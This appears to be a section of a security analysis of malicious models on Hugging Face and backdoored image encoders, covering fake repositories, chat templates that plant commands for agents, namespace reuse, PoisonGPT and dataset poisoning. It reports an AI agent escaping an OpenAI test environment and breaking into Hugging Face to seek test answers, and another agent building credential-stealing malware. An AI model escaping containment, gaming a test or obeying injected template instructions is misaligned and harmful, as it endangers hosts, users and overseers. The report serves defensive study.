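In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within weeks an account called Open-OSS was offering a fake version on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that Open-OSS copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation, but told users to start the model by running a script.

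The script first ran a dummy model and printed made-up training results. It then called a function whose name suggested that it checked the files' integrity. The function instead fetched a command from a public web page and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. On other systems the command failed silently.

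Pinning the repository would not have protected the user for long, because the attacker kept the command on a separate web page and could replace the malware at any time without changing any files on Hugging Face.

The repository became the hub's top trending model, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers the numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that look automatically generated. The download count is almost useless for estimating how many people ran the script, though it probably helped attract some of them.

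HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same script under another account, anthfu. Their names, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-35B, made them look like copies or conversions of well-known models. The Hacker News (2026) mentions a possible connection to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group, but the evidence is a server that two campaigns shared, which isn't enough to identify the attacker.

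The fake Qwen2 models nominally reached fewer people, but there is better evidence that they did damage. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 such repositories from seven accounts. The attacker targeted people who run models on GPU servers. If they loaded a fake model with trust_remote_code=True, its Python code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. Some versions also gave the attacker remote control of the server.

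The most popular of these repositories had 28,412 downloads and contained no model. Hugging Face's scanners didn't flag it, because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats rather than harmful behaviour in ordinary Python code. Pluto Security discovered the first wave through backup files that the attacker had left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts, but the attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories.

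The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, a small return for 32,000 downloads, which suggests that most of them didn't lead to a lasting infection. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

The attacker in JFrog's November case was an AI agent. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent published a fake model named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", whose configuration file pointed the loading library to malicious Python files. The code collected passwords and keys from the machine and sent them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the code on its own machine and published its own OpenAI key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13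 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The hub gave no warning about the account's second model, which also had no weights. Its code searched for settings and folders that suggest a particular platform for serving models to customers. An embedding API sends its customers only lists of numbers, which can't infect them with malware, but the API's provider can be infected if it loads a model from a hub. An attacker who gains control of the provider's server this way could swap the embeddings for all of its customers without tampering with any encoder.

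The repositories named in these cases all posed as language models. The same method would work with an image encoder that comes with custom code, but not through timm's ordinary loading function, which takes the architecture from the installed library.

### Malware stored beside the weights

The five models that malspark reported in November 2026 were working language models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) explains that two of them, from an account called Mir2k, had a Windows program attached to the end of their GGUF weight files. The software that runs GGUF models stops reading where the weights end, so the program had no effect on the model and couldn't start by itself.

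The attacker used the chat template to get users to run the hidden program. A chat template is a short script, in the same file, that arranges the user's messages before the model reads them. Mir2k's new template instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who pasted the line into a terminal would extract the hidden program and run it, giving the attacker access to passwords, screenshots and the webcam.

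Mir2k uploaded the models with clean templates, then changed the templates a few days later, on 26 November. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version would have had the hidden program on disk but not the instruction that activated it, so pinning helped in this case.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents that can run commands. When a message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script, so the attack did not require users to paste anything.

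People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face disabled them. Faisal notes that these figures count downloads, not people, and treats the first as an upper bound on affected users. It isn't strictly an upper bound, because another copy was on Ollama, a separate service for running models locally, but many who downloaded the files would never have run the command.

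Safetensors would have prevented only part of this attack. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃) cites a warning from Spectrum Security that the format doesn't allow extra data at the end of the file, but attackers can still alter the separate chat template. An encoder that only returns embeddings has no chat template, but someone who downloads a vision-language model to get its image encoder may receive a malicious template as well.

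malspark released a tool that removes the appended program and leaves the weights identical. That is the right repair for this attack, but it would also preserve any backdoor in the weights.

### What the large scans counted

malspark's scan covered every public model repository on Hugging Face, so it is tempting to conclude that only five of 3.27 million models are malicious. Two earlier scans found far more in much smaller samples. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, carried out one of them and cite the other, a study called MalHug.

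| Scan | Models examined | Reported malicious | Rate | What it looked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug | More than 705,000 | 91 | About 1 in 7,700 | Suspicious code in model files and loading scripts |
| Ali and Case, uploads from March to May 2026 | 145,000 | 41 | About 1 in 3,500 | Harmful actions while the model loads and runs |
| malspark, November 2026 | 3,273,389 | 5 | About 1 in 650,000 | Hidden programs and instructions in GGUF files and chat templates |

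The rates differ mainly because the scans looked for different things. Only 226,310 of the repositories in malspark's scan contained GGUF files, and none of the five malicious models it found used a pickle attack. The scan also covered the hub only as it was on 26 November, after Hugging Face had removed the repositories in the Pluto and JFrog reports that it knew about. The count of five therefore includes only malicious models that the scan's method could recognise on that date.

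Ali and Case ran each model in an isolated process and recorded its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. They gave vision models a random image as input. All 41 malicious models they found were on Hugging Face, and none of the 40,000 from ModelScope and Kaggle caused an alarm. They describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote access and had 108 downloads in the three days before they detected it. The other collected information about the computer and sent it out.

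PickleScan, one of the tools Hugging Face uses, recognised 56% of the 41 malicious models, while the best of the other scanners tested recognised 93%. The comparison favours the study's own detector, since nobody knows how many malicious models all of the tools missed, but it shows that a widely used scanner can overlook ordinary malware.

The two models from February 2025 avoided detection by PickleScan because their pickle files were deliberately broken. As Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains, Python runs a pickle file's instructions in order, so the malicious ones ran before the error appeared. PickleScan reported the error but not the malicious instructions. ReversingLabs, which found the models, thought they looked more like tests of a new method than an attack. The models stayed on the hub for more than eight months.

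None of these scans would find a BadEncoder backdoor, because it involves no malicious code and no unusual system calls.

Some malicious pages contain no model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* covers another JFrog finding. Attackers created 3,501 pages, mostly on 29 and 30 November 2026, in the part of Hugging Face that hosts applications. The pages advertised cheats for the game Roblox, and their links eventually led to malware. The attackers used the hub only as a respectable place to advertise, so this case shouldn't count as evidence about tampered encoders.

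### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An intruder at the hub could do more harm than an unknown uploader, because users already trust the names on the files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an intruder had broken into part of the company's production systems. The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the hub's dataset processing to run code on its servers, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the break-in through its monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts.

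At first Hugging Face knew only that AI agents had carried out the attack. Its later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), traced the attack to an OpenAI test of whether the company's models could find and exploit software flaws (summary quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The agent's recovered actions date from 9 to 13 July. It had escaped from OpenAI's test environment and used another company's server as a base. Hugging Face believes it was looking for the solutions to the test, and Fortune (2026) also reports that the models were searching for answers, not trying to cause damage. Hugging Face's account does not suggest that the agent tried to plant a backdoor in an encoder.

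People who download encoders mainly need to know whether the intruder changed any public files. Hugging Face first said it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or applications. It was more definite about its own software packages, which it said it had "verified clean". Eleven days later it reported that the intruder had read five customers' datasets connected with the test, and that no other models, datasets, applications or packages were affected.

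This finding is reassuring, but the company was reporting on its own systems. A user who recorded an encoder's SHA-256 hash before 9 July can independently check that one file by downloading it again and comparing the hashes. After a similar break-in at an embedding service, customers could only compare new embeddings with the reference embeddings they had saved.

The incident also shows that an intruder can get deep into a hub's systems and stay for days. This intruder left millions of popular files alone, apparently because it had no use for them. Someone who wanted to replace an encoder would still have to get write access to its repository and keep the new commit from being noticed.

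### Taking over or imitating a trusted name

Attackers can sometimes take over a trusted name without breaking into anything. *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), by Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, describes one method. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Any program that still refers to that address will load the new owner's files.

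This can happen even if the original owner has moved the model elsewhere. Hugging Face normally redirects requests from the old address to the new one. But if the old account disappears and an attacker registers its name, a model the attacker uploads at the old address takes priority over the redirect. The developer's code stays the same and may have worked for years.

The model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both listed models from deleted Hugging Face accounts. Researchers at Unit 42 registered the abandoned account names and uploaded models containing remote-access code under them. When they deployed these models from the catalogues, they gained access to the machines that ran them. Customers who chose Google or Microsoft to avoid unknown suppliers could therefore still have received a model from one.

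The harm here was again in code, but the same method could deliver an encoder with altered weights. Pinning a full commit hash is a good defence, because the attacker's new repository wouldn't contain that commit and the download would fail. The inactive accounts among Hugging Face's largest suppliers are not at risk from this method while they exist.

PoisonGPT is the closest demonstration here to a malicious encoder on a hub. In 2023, researchers at the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to change one fact. The altered model gave Yuri Gagarin as the first person to land on the moon. The researchers uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name EleuterAI, which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI.

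The researchers compared the altered model with the original on ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise toxic language, and accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. As with BadEncoder, a user who checked ordinary performance would have found nothing wrong. Unlike BadEncoder, PoisonGPT had no hidden trigger. It gave the wrong answer about the moon landing whenever someone asked the question, but an investigator would have to think of asking it.

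PoisonGPT shows that an impersonator could put altered weights on the hub under a plausible name, but not that many users would choose them. Anyone who suspected the model could have compared its weights with EleutherAI's original, and users can check a copy of CLIP or DINOv3 in the same way.

### Backdoors that an honest supplier didn't intend

A released encoder can have a backdoor that nobody planted. While testing a detector, Hanxun Huang and colleagues found one in a popular model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and publishes models of the same kind as OpenAI's CLIP (*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, 2025). The backdoor came from CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web.

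CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions. If many training pictures share an unusual visual pattern and the same caption, the encoder can learn to connect the two so strongly that the pattern outweighs everything else in a picture. A deliberate poisoning attack works the same way, except that an attacker chooses the pattern and caption. This case fits the last supplier position in the table at the start, an honest supplier with poisoned data, although nobody seems to have poisoned the data on purpose.

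The detector identifies poisoned training pictures by their embeddings, which usually have far fewer close neighbours than those of ordinary pictures. Huang and colleagues could scan the whole of CC3M in about 15 minutes with four large graphics cards. The scan requires the training pictures, so an outsider can't do the same for an encoder such as DINOv2, whose training collection Meta hasn't released.

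The finding is partly reassuring because it shows that independent researchers can discover a backdoor in the weights of a popular model. But people had already been using the model when the researchers found the backdoor, and finding it took an examination of the training data with a method designed for this kind of backdoor. An attacker who had learned of the trigger first could have used it without supplying an encoder.

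Deliberately poisoning a web collection is also cheap. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied collections such as LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million picture addresses and captions but not the pictures themselves. Anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures from the original websites. The attack takes advantage of the delay:

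1. The maintainers publish the list of addresses and captions.
2. Some of the websites' domain names expire because the owners stop paying for them.
3. The attacker buys these names and puts different pictures at the old addresses.
4. The next person to download the collection trains an encoder on the attacker's pictures.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Huang and colleagues describe 0.01% as enough for an almost perfect attack success rate on CLIP. Combining the two results may understate the difficulty of the attack, because the second comes from experiments in which researchers chose both the pictures and the captions. Someone who buys an expired domain can change only the pictures. To connect a trigger with stop signs, they would need addresses whose captions already mention stop signs, and there may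 not be enough of these for sale.

The attacker also has to wait for someone to download the collection and train a useful encoder on it. Buying a domain today can't affect a CLIP model trained in 2022. Maintainers can defend against the attack by publishing a hash of each picture, so that anyone who downloads the collection can reject pictures that have changed. This check also rejects harmless pictures that a website has resized or recompressed.

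A poisoned encoder passes hash and signature checks, and API customers are as exposed to it as people who download the weights. The API provider may be better able to investigate if it trained the encoder itself and kept the training images.

### The missing case

None of these incidents involved a deliberately backdoored image encoder in use, or an embedding service that altered its output to cheat a customer. The OpenCLIP backdoor was apparently accidental, and PoisonGPT was a demonstration with a language model. The latest incident dates from the end of November 2026.

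It is hard to know how much weight to give this absence. Suppose that n backdoored encoders are in use and each has a probability d of being discovered and reported. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of hearing about none of them is

(1 − d)^n

If ten malicious encoders had been released and each had a 5% chance of being discovered, there would be a 60% chance of no report at all. If the chance of discovery were 90%, as it might be for clumsy malware, the chance of no report would be one in ten billion. Both discovery rates are invented, but the true rate for backdoored weights is probably much closer to 5%.

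Malware leaves plenty of evidence. It connects to unfamiliar servers, slows the machine down and steals things whose loss people notice, and companies such as HiddenLayer and JFrog are paid to look for it. A backdoored encoder causes an occasional wrong label, which the user will probably blame on the classifier. Hub scanners don't look for backdoors in learned weights, and the available backdoor detectors miss some attacks.

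An embedding service that swaps a few vectors would be even harder to catch. Outside researchers have no public file to examine. Only the provider and the customer ever have the evidence, and the customer may not have saved it. A customer who does notice a swap may accept a refund and never publish anything.

The absence of reported backdoors is more informative for some encoders than for others. Researchers have studied OpenAI's CLIP for years, using many detectors, and would probably have found a crude patch backdoor in the original weights. But perhaps nobody except the uploader has ever examined a converted copy with a few hundred downloads.
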